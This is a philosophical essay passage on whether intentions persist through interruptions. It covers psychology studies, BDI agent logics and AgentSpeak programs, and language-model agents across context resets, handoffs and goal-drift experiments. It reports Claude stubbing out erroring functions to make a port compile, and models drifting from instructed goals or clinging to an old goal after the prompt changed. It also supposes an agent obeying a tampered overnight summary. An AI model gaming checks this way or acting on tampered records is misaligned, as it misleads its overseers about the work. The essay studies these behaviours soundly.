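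Identifying the tasks that doctors resumed also depended on the observer's judgement. She kept each suspended task open on a handheld computer and added later pieces to it. One task was interrupted thirteen times and so had fourteen pieces. Each time, she had to recognise whether a doctor was continuing the same task or starting a similar one. This is easier when a doctor returns to a half-written discharge summary than when a doctor talks to the same nurse about the same patient for a second time.

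Doctors who returned to a task didn't always do everything they had set out to do. After correcting for longer tasks being interrupted more often, the researchers found that doctors spent less time on interrupted tasks than on comparable uninterrupted ones. They suggest that the doctors worked faster to make up the time, or left parts out. A doctor who comes back to an examination and skips the last two checks has resumed it, but perhaps with a smaller aim. She may have dropped the checks deliberately or forgotten them, and the record of her movements would look the same either way.

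### Knowing the task and not doing it

Altmann and Trafton mention 1996 research by John Duncan and colleagues on what they called goal neglect. Patients with frontal lobe damage could talk about a task and showed that they understood it, but couldn't seem to carry it out. A baker with this condition might tell her neighbour that the flour goes in next, and then stand beside the bowl without adding it.

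Such patients are a problem for the view that a person still has an intention as long as she gives the right answer when asked. They also cast doubt on the idea that memory for facts is enough to get people through a task, since they seem to have the facts. But it isn't clear whether they have an intention that fails to control what they do, or understand the instructions without ever having formed an intention to follow them. They would fail one condition of the test for a surviving intention that Bratman's theory suggests, which is returning to the task at the right moment, but either explanation could account for that. And since they have difficulty carrying out a task at all, their failure doesn't show that an interruption destroyed an intention they once had.

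Ovsiankina (later Rickers-Ovsiankina) found in 1937 that people with schizophrenia were less likely than others to resume interrupted tasks. She attributed this to an inability to keep one tension separate from another. In a 1942 study, a few hyperactive children never resumed their tasks. Ghibellini and Meier infer that resumption depends on being able to maintain a goal. That is probably right, but the 1942 study had only nine children, including the healthy ones. A child may also fail to return because something else has caught his attention, whether or not he could have kept the goal in mind with fewer distractions.

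In 1969 the psychiatrist Abraham Malerstein gave a puzzle to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, and to hospitalised alcoholics and members of staff. He interrupted them with another task and then left the room. The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome went back to the puzzle less often than healthy people did, but some went back even though they couldn't recall having worked on it.

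If these patients were resuming, then people can resume an activity without knowing it. A patient fitting a piece would know that he was doing a puzzle, but not that he was continuing one. This would fit Altmann and Trafton's account of cues, in which seeing an object can revive a goal. It would also suggest that an intention can survive without any of the beliefs about earlier progress that an ordinary baker relies on.

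But the patients had twenty minutes to fill and a puzzle in front of them, so they may have returned to it only because they were bored. Malerstein also acknowledged that his manner or a passing remark might have influenced them. A further test would be to leave similar patients alone with a puzzle that someone else had half finished. If they took it up just as often, their own earlier work would not explain why, and they would be starting a new activity because the materials were there. If they took up their own puzzles more often, they would have kept something from the first attempt that they couldn't report, though it would be hard to say whether it was an intention or only a feeling of familiarity.

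## Logics and programs that suspend and resume intentions

Some computer programs store intentions explicitly in memory, so their designers can check whether an intention has persisted by printing what is there at any moment. Someone watching an amnesic patient return to a puzzle can't tell whether he has kept an intention from his first attempt. Many of these programs are based on the work of Bratman, who collaborated with the artificial intelligence researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack to turn his planning theory into a software design.

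### A design built around plans

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) start from the fact that thinking takes time. While a program works out the best thing to do, the world may change and make its answer useless. Planning programs of the time typically assumed that nothing would change while they planned. Bratman and colleagues propose instead that an agent's existing plans should limit how much it needs to think about.

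Programs built on this idea are called BDI agents, for belief, desire and intention. The 1988 design has separate stores for beliefs, desires and the plans the agent has adopted, plus a library of recipes. A baker may know how to make a trifle without planning to make one, in which case the recipe is in her library but not among her intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the three attitudes as the agent's information, its motivation and the results of its deliberation.

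When the friend's invitation arrives at 10:25, the process that detects opportunities proposes taking the lift to the concert. A filter then compares this option with the adopted plans, finds that it conflicts with finishing the cake, and discards it before the agent weighs the concert against the cake. The evening train passes the filter, so the agent considers it. The filter is useful only if it takes much less work than deliberating. It might therefore check only whether two activities overlap in time, which could let through some options that conflict with the plans or block some that don't.

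The agent also needs a way to give up a plan when something important happens. A second part of the filter, the override, lists conditions under which the agent considers an option that conflicts with a plan. If the friend were offering a lift to see the baker's injured son, the agent would suspend the relevant part of its plan and weigh that part against going, and it might still decide to keep the plan.

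This design helps to classify the baker who spends a minute comparing the concert with the cake and then chooses the cake. Her plan can stay in the store during that minute, while she reconsiders whether to follow it. Suspending a plan in this sense differs from pausing work on it. The baker could keep whisking while she reconsiders, and when she goes to the door she stops working without reconsidering anything.

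Bratman thought that a person must reconsider a plan when doing so is obviously worthwhile. But he conjectured that a theory without this requirement might be better for designing planning programs. A designer can choose whichever rules for reconsidering give the best results over time, even if those rules sometimes keep the program on an obviously worse plan. So the fact that a design works well isn't by itself evidence about what is rational for people.

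### A goal with conditions for dropping it

The 1988 design leaves open exactly when an agent may give up a plan. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, answered this with a logical definition of a persistent goal. If x is the agent and p is what she wants to bring about, the definition is:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE([BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, NEVER p)], ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

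In words, she has the goal that p will be true later, she believes that it isn't true yet, and she won't drop the goal before she believes either that p is true or that it never will be. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* describes an agent with this kind of commitment as fanatical. A baker who had it would have to finish her cake even after learning that her guests weren't coming. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a relativised goal, which depends on a further condition q, here that people are coming to tea. The agent may then also drop the goal if she stops believing q:

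BEFORE([BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, NEVER p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)], ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Both definitions allow the baker's pause. At 10:25 she still has the goal of a finished cake, and she believes that it isn't finished but can be. Neither formula requires her to be working on it.

But nothing in the theory requires her to go back to the cake either. Suppose she turns on the radio when the neighbour leaves, and listens until the eggs have collapsed and it is too late to start again. She now believes there will never be a cake for tea, so she may drop the goal. She has met the definition throughout, although she did nothing for the cake after 10:20. The theory needs something more to make her return, such as a rule that she acts on her goal when she has the chance.

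Forgetting causes a different problem. If the baker forgets her cake at 10:30, she loses the goal without believing that the cake is done, impossible or no longer needed. The definition depends on what happens later, so it implies that she never had a persistent goal, even while she was beating the eggs. The same is true of a baker who drops the plan on a whim. Yet at 10:15 both may be in the same state of mind as a baker who goes on to finish. The definition seems better suited to specifying how an ideal agent should behave than to describing what someone intends at a given moment.

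### What her current strategy would bring about

In *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action*, Müller (2005) extends stit logic to describe what an agent is doing now. The basic statement about action in stit logic is that an agent "sees to it that" something is so. The logic represents time as a tree with one past and many possible futures, and the agent's choices determine which branches remain open. Earlier versions can't describe someone who is peeling an apple but never finishes, because in them, if someone sees to it that an apple will be peeled, the apple will be peeled.

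Müller adds the agent's current strategy, which gives a default for each choice that she will face. She can't make those choices yet, and when the time comes she can depart from the default. He then defines a new operator, "istit", for "is seeing to it that". An agent is seeing to it that φ if and only if

1. φ is true in every future that her current strategy allows, and
2. φ is false in at least one future that is still possible.

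The second condition stops her from getting credit for something that would happen anyway.

Let φ be "there will be a cake". At 10:25 the baker's strategy is to hear the neighbour out, go back to the kitchen, fold in the flour and put the tin in the oven. There will be a cake in every future in which she follows this strategy, but there will be none if she gets into her friend's car. Both conditions therefore hold, so while she stands at the door she is seeing to it that there will be a cake. If she gives up, her strategy changes and she immediately stops seeing to it that there will be a cake, though nothing has happened in the kitchen.

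Müller also defines refraining as not doing something that one could be doing with a different strategy. By this definition, the baker who gives up at the door is refraining from baking and the one who pauses is not, although neither is near the eggs.

Müller compares his strategies with Dowty's normal futures, which he thinks Dowty left unexplained. The two differ if the baker gives up at 10:24 but will agree at 10:28 to bake for the school fair, using the same eggs. Dowty's rule seems to count her as baking in between. If her strategy contains only what she now plans, Müller's rule correctly counts her as not baking at 10:26, because she has no plan to bake then. But for simplicity he assumes that a strategy gives a default for every possible choice, and few people have plans for every request a neighbour might make. If we fill in the missing default with what she would in fact choose,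 we are again predicting her choices rather than describing her plans.

The first condition is also very strict, because the strategy has to secure the result whatever else happens. Perhaps nobody has such a strategy for anything worth doing. Müller suggests using models that include only the possibilities that matter in the situation described. We can then leave out the water coming through the baker's wall, and say that she was baking until it reached the eggs. But then whether she was baking depends on what the modeler chooses to leave out.

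The operator doesn't distinguish being partway through an action from planning to start it, either. On Tuesday evening the baker's strategy may already lead to a cake, so by the definition she is already seeing to it that there will be one. Rao and Georgeff give a similar account in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, where an agent moves from beliefs to goals to intentions by removing branches from a tree of possible futures. Neither account records how much of an action the agent has completed, only the outcome she is heading towards.

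### The baker as a program

AgentSpeak, a programming language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, does keep such a record. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) sets out the rules by which its programs run. Each plan in an agent's library has a trigger, a context that must fit the agent's beliefs when it chooses the plan, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of partly completed plans, with the current one at the top.

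Here is a small library for the baker. An exclamation mark shows a subgoal, for which the program has to find a further plan.

| Plan | Trigger | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAKE | Goal of making a cake | There are eggs and flour | !batter, !bake |
| BATTER | Subgoal !batter | None | beat eggs, fold in flour, fill tin |
| DOOR | The bell rings | None | open door, listen, close door |

When the program reaches a subgoal, it takes the whole stack out of its set of intentions and stores it with a request for a plan. Once it has chosen a plan, it puts that plan on top of the stack and returns the stack to the set. The bell is unrelated to any subgoal, so the program starts a separate stack for it. Suppose that listening consists of many short actions and the programmer has given callers priority over cooking. The morning then goes as follows, with the top plan of each stack first.

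| Time | What happens | Baking stack | Door stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The program adopts the goal | CAKE: !batter, !bake | None |
| Next step | It reaches !batter and sets the stack aside | CAKE: !batter, !bake (stored with the request) | None |
| Next step | It finds a plan and takes the stack up again | BATTER: beat eggs, fold in flour, fill tin; CAKE: !batter, !bake | None |
| 10:20 | The eggs are ready and the bell rings | BATTER: fold in flour, fill tin; CAKE: !batter, !bake | DOOR: open door, listen, close door |
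| 10:25 | The neighbour is talking | BATTER: fold in flour, fill tin; CAKE: !batter, !bake | DOOR: listen, close door |
| 10:32 | The program closes the door and deletes the finished stack | BATTER: fold in flour, fill tin; CAKE: !batter, !bake | None |
| 10:36 | The flour is in | BATTER: fill tin; CAKE: !batter, !bake | None |
| 10:40 | The tin is full, so the program deletes BATTER and the subgoal it served | CAKE: !bake | None |

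The baking stack doesn't change between 10:20 and 10:32. It records that there is a cake to finish and that the flour comes next. If the program had deleted this stack at 10:24 and built another at 10:28 for the school fair, a printout from 10:26 would contain no baking stack.

A pause in the ordinary sense can correspond to several different states of an AgentSpeak program. When the bell interrupts the baking, the stack stays in the set of active intentions and the program doesn't select it during the talk, so the baking isn't suspended in AgentSpeak's technical sense. The program does suspend the stack briefly while it searches for a way to make the batter, which is part of making the cake. If the program sends another agent a question, such as whether the neighbour can spare some jam, it sets the stack aside in a third place until an answer arrives.

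The programmer has to write a selection function, which chooses the stack to work on at each cycle and so determines when the program returns to the cake. If the function always gives callers priority and the neighbours keep coming, the eggs will go flat while the baking stack remains intact. Like Cohen and Levesque's definition, the rules therefore preserve the intention without guaranteeing a return. If the function instead alternates between stacks, the program will keep interrupting the conversation with the neighbour to try to fold in flour.

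The rules even allow something like a lapse. Suppose the only plan for !bake requires a working oven, and the power is off when the program looks for a plan. No plan applies, so in the basic version of the rules the program discards the request along with the stack stored inside it. The goal of making a cake is then lost without any decision to give it up. Vieira and colleagues note that, in practice, such a failure normally starts a recovery procedure instead.

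### Coming back to a changed kitchen

Later researchers added more explicit ways to stop and restart. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008), in *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*, describe an agent that regularly reviews its goals and may suspend some until a better time. Harland, Morley and colleagues, in *Aborting, Suspending, and Resuming Goals and Plans in BDI Agents*, developed mechanisms for suspending plans as well as goals. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* gives each goal a state and defines operations for dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming it.

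*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) summarises this life-cycle. A goal starts as pending and becomes active when the agent begins to pursue it. It can then become suspended, aborted or successful. A suspended goal can become active again, or return to pending if the agent may need a new plan. The baker's goal would be pending on Tuesday evening, active at ten on Wednesday and suspended at the door. These states distinguish planning to bake from being partway through baking, a distinction that Müller's operator leaves out.

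Programmers use "suspended" more widely than most people would use "paused", though. Stringer and colleagues report a proposal by Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher to suspend a goal while a long action is running, so that the agent can do other things and watch for signs that the action has succeeded or failed. The baker's goal would then be suspended while the cake is in the oven, even though the cake is baking as planned. Many BDI languages use a cruder solution and stop the whole agent until the action is over, which would prevent the baker from answering the door while the cake is in the oven.

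An agent that resumes a goal also has to find out what has changed. AgentSpeak tests a plan's context only when it chooses the plan. If the cat knocks the bowl over at 10:26, the program will still try to fold in the flour at 10:32, unless the programmer has foreseen the accident. Wray and Laird (2003) found the same kind of mistake in an experimental block-stacking system, described in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*. Their agent had recorded that a space on the table was empty and was about to put a block there when someone put another block in that space. The agent kept the old record and would have tried to put its block in the occupied space.

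Wray and Laird's larger example is a program that flies simulated military aircraft, with more than 450 subtasks. It counts the enemy planes and chooses a defensive attack because they outnumber its own side. If one of them flees, the numbers may become equal, in which case the program should go on the offensive, but the old count is still in its memory. The programmer could write a rule to correct each record, but would have to foresee every way in which a change in one subtask could affect another. Wray and Laird prefer to build the check into the architecture. In one version, the agent stores each subtask with the facts that led to it and deletes the subtask as soon as one of those facts stops being true.

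With this safeguard, the baker's program would delete the subtask of folding in the flour when it detected that the bowl was on the floor. It would keep the goal of making a cake and look for another way to achieve it, probably by breaking fresh eggs. Combining these checks with Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal gives a list of what the program should test at 10:32.

| Question | If the answer is no |
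|---|---|
| Is the cake still unfinished? | The goal is successful, perhaps because her son finished the cake |
| Can she still make one in time? | She aborts the goal |
| Are people still coming to tea? | She drops the goal |
| Are the eggs still usable? | The goal becomes pending and she makes a new plan |

If every answer is yes, the goal becomes active and she folds in the flour. By asking these questions, she checks that she still has her reasons to continue. She doesn't decide again whether to bake by comparing the cake with everything else she could do that morning.

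### Reactions that belong to a goal

Wu emphasises, in an account of vigilance, that a person who is away from an unfinished task often stays alert to whatever affects it. Ordinary BDI languages do not link reactions of this kind to the goals they serve. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues point out in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2020) that a plan triggered by an event can run without any explicit goal. For example, a program can send a robot to its charger when the battery is low without recording the reason, even though the programmer knows it.

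They therefore put the rules for reacting inside the plan for a goal. The baker's plan for a cake could contain a rule to open the oven if she smells burning. The rule applies only while she has the goal, and the action it produces joins the baking stack. When something happens, the program searches all its current stacks, including those it isn't working on, for rules that apply. So the baker would notice the smell even while she was listening to her neighbour. The program would answer the door only if it were also pursuing a second goal, such as attending to callers, whose plan contained a rule about the bell. Opening the door would then join the stack for that goal, not the baking stack. The program's memory would then contain an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" for each thing it was doing.

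The program also checks at every cycle whether any of its goals have been achieved, and removes those that have. If the baker's son finished baking the cake while she was next door, she wouldn't go back to mixing it when she came home. This check takes some extra computation at each step. Bordini and colleagues tested their design on programs that invite bids for a task and award a contract. The new version was faster than the ordinary one, though they warn that this may be specific to that application. The tests measured only speed, so they don't show how well such a program handles interruptions.

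### What a working program is evidence for

Programs like these settle one doubt about the theories, which was how an intention could last through twelve minutes without producing any movement towards the cake. The baking stack lasts that long, and nobody needs to suppose that the program is thinking about eggs in the meantime. With the stack, the difference between resuming and starting again also doesn't depend on the baker's movements or the bowl of eggs.

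It is less clear how much of Bratman's theory the programs support. AgentSpeak's basic rules have no equivalent of the filter in the 1988 design. If the friend's invitation triggers a plan for going to the concert, the program adds a new stack without checking whether it conflicts with the cake. The program fails one part of the test for a surviving intention, because its plan to bake doesn't rule out the car, but it can still resume baking after a doorbell. So building in all the roles Bratman describes is enough to produce resumption, but not all of them are necessary.

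Resuming an interrupted activity may not require a stored intention. A baking program could check the kitchen every minute and do whatever the scene suggests, such as folding in flour whenever it finds beaten eggs. After most interruptions, it would behave just like a program that keeps its suspended intentions on a stack. But if someone else had left the eggs there, only the program without a stack would start finishing that person's cake. Psychologists have the same difficulty telling whether interrupted people are resuming a stored intention or responding to what they see.

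The programs also don't show how human memory works. A designer could make the entries in a stack fade, as people's goals do in Altmann and Trafton's model, but would only be copying what psychologists had already found.

The hardest question is whether the stack is an intention or only functions like one in some respects. Vieira and colleagues say that there is in general no principled way to attribute beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary piece of software, so they rely on a precise definition of what it means for an AgentSpeak agent to believe or intend something. Under that definition, the program intends to bake a cake at 10:25, and they can prove things about what it will do. But the definition applies only to AgentSpeak programs, and it can't establish that a program intends in the same sense as the baker.

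Someone who thinks that an intention is whatever plays the right roles in planning and action may be satisfied with a sufficiently complete program. Anscombe would also want to know whether the program knows what it is doing, and Tenenbaum whether it is pursuing an end at all. A printout of the stack doesn't settle either question. A programmer could make the program print "I am baking a cake" whenever there was something on the stack, but could just as easily make it print that when the stack was empty.

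## Whether language-model agents act on an intention over time

A BDI agent stores its intentions separately, and fixed rules determine what each entry does. A language-model agent works from ordinary text, and the effect of that text depends on what the model has learned to do with it. During a pause, the text is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent still intends than a BDI agent's intention stack would be.

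### From one call to the next

Suppose the baker asks a language-model agent to convert the 240 recipes on her website from ounces to grams, leaving the spoon measures alone. A program called a harness sends the model a text containing general instructions (the system prompt) and her request. The model outputs a command to open the first recipe. The harness runs the command, appends the command and its result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model in the next call. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is done.

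The model's context is the text it receives at a call. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same while it works, so they contain no record of how far it has got with the baker's recipes. Companies that run models often store intermediate calculations to save time, but they could redo these from the text. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the model can edit its context like any other file. Such an agent could delete the baker's request from its context and have no trace of it at the next call.

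When a model's context is nearly full, many harnesses have the model summarize it and then start a new context from the summary. Under one of the prompts in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), the summary should include the task, its rules, the work done so far, findings, approvals and next steps. The model then receives its summary under the heading "Summary of earlier work (written by you before a context reset)", with an instruction to continue.

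Other systems keep more of this information outside the context. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a newly started agent reads separate files for the state of the work, past decisions and open tasks. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports that simply asking for a summary led to poor continuations, and that a chronological, step-by-step account worked better. If a session crashes before the summary is written, a separate agent writes it from the record.

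Suppose the baker closes her laptop at 11 p.m., after the agent has converted 90 recipes, and reopens it at 7 a.m. At recipe 170, the harness replaces the full context with a summary.

| What the agent needs | Where it is | After the night | After the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baker's request | Context | Unchanged | As the summary words it, unless the harness adds the original |
| The converted recipes | Files on the website | Unchanged | Unchanged |
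| Which recipe comes next | Context and a progress file | Unchanged | In the file, and probably the summary |
| Why it skipped the treacle tart | Context | Unchanged | Gone, unless the summary mentions it |
| How to convert ounces | Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The agent's saved context doesn't fade overnight. It would be the same after ten years, whereas a person's goal fades within seconds in Altmann and Trafton's model. But the language model doesn't run between eleven and seven, so the agent isn't waiting during that time. Unlike the baker, who can notice from her door that the neighbour is leaving, the agent can't notice that the laptop is open until the harness calls the language model again.

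An abrupt stop can leave a gap in an agent's record. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested agents on research projects lasting 12 to 24 hours, during which networks failed and machines crashed. One type of agent was restarted by pasting its earlier record into a new session, cut to 140,000 characters if it was too long. Any commands at the end that had no result yet were also removed. If the recipe agent were restarted this way just after sending a command to change recipe 91, its record would not show the command, and it would have to open the recipe to find out whether the change had been made.

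### Taking over half-finished work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much the record matters. They gave a coding agent 75 programming problems and stopped it at fixed points, such as just after its first edit, which produced 181 states of partly finished work. A second agent then took over with the files alone, the files and the full record, or the files and a note. They tried three models as the second agent, in 2,172 runs. The results below are for one Qwen model taking over from another, and they count each command and each result as an event.

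| What the successor received | Problems solved | Median number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and full record | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and note with fixed headings | 50.8% | 55 |

The notes roughly halved the work but made no statistically significant difference to Qwen's success. In 61 of the 181 states, the first agent had already solved the problem, so the second only had to avoid breaking the solution. Successors that had only the files needed the most events when the first agent had just responded to a failed test. They could not tell from the code what had failed or why the code had changed.

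KC and Budathoki treat the second run as a different agent. But if both runs use the same model and the second has the full record, it is hard to say why this counts as one agent taking over from another rather than one agent resuming. Their prompt presented the record as historical evidence that the successor should check. If it had presented the record as the successor's own, the successor would have had no way to tell whether that was true.

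A short note can be enough to resume a task when its writer knows what the reader will need. In a small artificial test in *The Agent Board* (2026), a model that resumed from a checklist succeeded in all 20 runs with the longest history. It did equally well when given the full history, but had to read 8,308 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) instead of about 640. However, the task depended on only four short facts.

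*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested models that had to learn how unfamiliar worlds worked over several attempts. When only a note passed from one attempt to the next, the models lost 19 to 48 per cent of what they gained from their history, and better instructions for writing the note didn't prevent this. Some rules take several attempts to notice, so an early note can't include them.

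These losses are of information the agent has found, and an agent could lose all of it and still pursue the same task. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) draws a related distinction between recovering earlier information and using it to continue the work. All six models it tested recovered more of the evidence from a structured record, but this doesn't by itself show that they would act on that evidence.

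### Changing the task while the agent is working

An agent may also have to revise what it is doing halfway through. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, took 165 tasks from an existing test in which agents use websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty first request and a later message that put it right by adding a detail, correcting one or withdrawing one. The researchers let an agent work on the first request alone, then replayed its run, inserted the message 60 per cent of the way through and let it continue from the page it had reached. Their counts of successful runs give these rates for a single message:

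| Model | Detail added | Detail corrected | Detail withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| Range without the message | 8–13% | 1–5% | 13–30% |

The table doesn't show how much harm the interruption did, because no agent received the complete request at the start. Opus failed nearly half the tasks, but it might have failed many of them anyway. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

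When a model succeeded both with and without an added detail, it took slightly fewer actions on average with the detail. This suggests that the agents resumed the task from the pages they had reached and the forms they had filled in, rather than starting over.

The researchers describe one failure in detail. An agent was using a map to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. It had already filled in the starting point when the user told it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent may have acknowledged the change, but it left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the form and had the map calculate the route again. The failed run shows how an agent could accept a new plan and still act on the old one.

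### Drifting from a goal

The agents in that test worked without a break. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the baker's, in which agents had to leave a goal and come back to it. Each agent managed an imaginary investment fund. It was instructed to keep the fund's emissions low, but first to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It had to check the size and switch back without a reminder. The experiment therefore tests two of the four signs that an intention has survived, which are watching for the moment to return and returning at that moment.

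The researchers measured drift through action by comparing the share of its budget that an agent put into low-emission stocks with the share it chose when it had never pursued profit. If the shares were 60 and 80 per cent, the drift was 0.2. They also measured drift through inaction, which was the agent's failure to sell the high-emission stocks it had bought earlier.

The experiments covered four models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after pursuing profit for 64 rounds (more than 90,000 tokens). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Drift through inaction was consistently greater. For example, an agent could start buying the right stocks but still keep the wrong ones.

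When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. The content of the text after the original instruction therefore seems to matter more than its length. The researchers suspect that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

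Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. All except GPT-4o mini kept to their goal through thirty rounds of emails and news that pressed them to abandon it. The researchers then had each model continue from a record in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted before, now generally drifted further. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it, rather like the patients with frontal lobe damage who could describe a task but not do it. Only GPT-5.1 was resilient throughout. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put a queue of patients in order, so the effect depends a good deal on the task.

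Another of their experiments bears more directly on where a goal is stored. After fifteen rounds, they rewrote the system prompt to give the opposite goal but left the model's earlier actions in the context. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3 and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although no instruction to pursue it remained. For these models, a record of having pursued a goal had some of the effect of an instruction. We therefore can't tell what such an agent will do just by reading its stated task.

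### Whose port was it?

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in eleven days. He used about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to many sessions of a model. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with sixteen sessions each. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so his account is not independent. However, Willison (2026) found an unreleased version number of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the Rust version.

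Sumner decided to attempt the port, translating everything at once and keeping the original structure. He then talked with Claude for three hours about how to translate particular patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for later sessions. Another file listed how long each piece of data should remain in memory. Sumner expected the attempt to fail at first, but after a few days he decided to merge the result. In his account, nobody else could make or give up that decision.

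Most sessions had a much smaller task, such as translating one file. The reviewing sessions received only a set of changes, without the reasoning behind them, and instructions to assume that the code was wrong. The order of the work came from whoever had planned the whole, as it does when a novice follows a recipe line by line. But Sumner didn't do all the planning. One workflow decided where to put interdependent parts of the code and recorded the decisions, and a second workflow then rearranged the code. The system had settled on a plan and carried it out later, through different sessions.

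The sessions sometimes followed Sumner's words but missed his purpose. When he wanted all the code to compile, Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewers, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours. His correction makes sense only if the aim of the port was a working program, and at that point Sumner, not Claude, was keeping to that aim.

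Claude also made a smaller mistake that looks like a lapse. It wrote a temporary value into the code that stores file names, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right one. No session did so before the merge, and some real projects hit the resulting limit. The comment recorded the remaining work as clearly as the baker's note on the counter, but nothing prompted anyone to return to it.

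Sumner's intention organised the whole port, within which the system carried out plans it had partly made. If he had given up on the fifth day, the workflows could have kept producing Rust code, but no one would still have intended to replace Bun with it.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, also measures tasks by human working time. It defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Menon and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But a model with an eight-hour horizon hasn't necessarily kept an intention for eight hours. It may finish an eight-hour task in minutes without a break, or do a small part in each of many sessions.

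### Four views of what the agent has

Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat a complex system as a rational agent with goals if this helps us predict what it does. Arike and colleagues adopt this approach and make no claims about what happens inside their models. On this view, an agent has whatever intentions best explain its behaviour. This works well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since someone who assumed that it still aimed to cut emissions could have predicted its purchases after 64 rounds of profit-seeking. It works less well for a model that continues whatever pattern is in its record. We could say that such a model intends to do what GPT-4o mini was doing, but assuming that it copies the pattern leads to the same predictions and also covers cases where the pattern serves no purpose.

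*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) rejects both this approach and functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. Keshet argues that a language model maps inputs to probable outputs, and that any aims it seems to have are derived, not its own. It is neither guided by reasons nor committed to what it produces, and the randomness in how its words are sampled isn't choice. But Keshet is asking about moral responsibility, which may require more than intention does, since a cat can intend to catch a bird without being morally responsible for it.

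*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no strong evidence that such systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It discusses Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that this leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally. A plan file raises the same issue. It may well be about recipes, but that doesn't establish an intention to act on it.

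On the functional view, an agent has an intention if something in it plays the roles that Bratman gives to intentions. The main advantage of this view is that we can test each role separately, by offering the recipe agent a conflicting job or by hiding what it needs for the next step. The results on goal drift suggest that some agents would pass some of these tests and fail others. One objection is that the model relies too heavily on the harness, which stores the plan and controls when the model is called again. But people also rely on calendars and alarm clocks, and a functionalist can say that the intention belongs to the model and harness together.

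A follower of Anscombe would ask whether the agent knows what it is doing without observing itself. The recipe agent can answer the baker's question without opening a recipe, which counts in favour of its having such knowledge. Arike and colleagues also found that the goals models stated at the end of a run largely matched how far they had drifted. However, the recipe agent answers by reading a record of its own commands, much as somebody else could. A defender might reply that a person also remembers what she has been doing, and that the context is the agent's memory. The agent that agreed to start from Randyland is a harder case. Its mistake was in what it did, as Anscombe would expect, but it gave no sign of recognising that anything needed correcting.

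On the fourth view, the plan is only a text that the model reads afresh at each call. If someone changed "grams" to "cups" in the agent's summary overnight, the agent would very probably convert the remaining recipes to cups, with nothing in it to prevent this. It would be like Leonard Shelby in *Memento*, who relies on notes he can't remember writing. The reply is that an AgentSpeak interpreter also rereads its stack every cycle, and would execute an altered stack just as readily. So if a stack can be an intention, rereading doesn't disqualify a text from being one. Unlike Shelby, the model also has a settled habit, from its training, of acting on the instructions it reads, though it would act the same way on any note in the right format, including a stranger's.

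### The accounts of human action

The agent still has 150 recipes to go when the laptop is shut at three in the morning. The table applies the accounts of human action to this case.

| Account | Is the agent still intentionally converting the recipes? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
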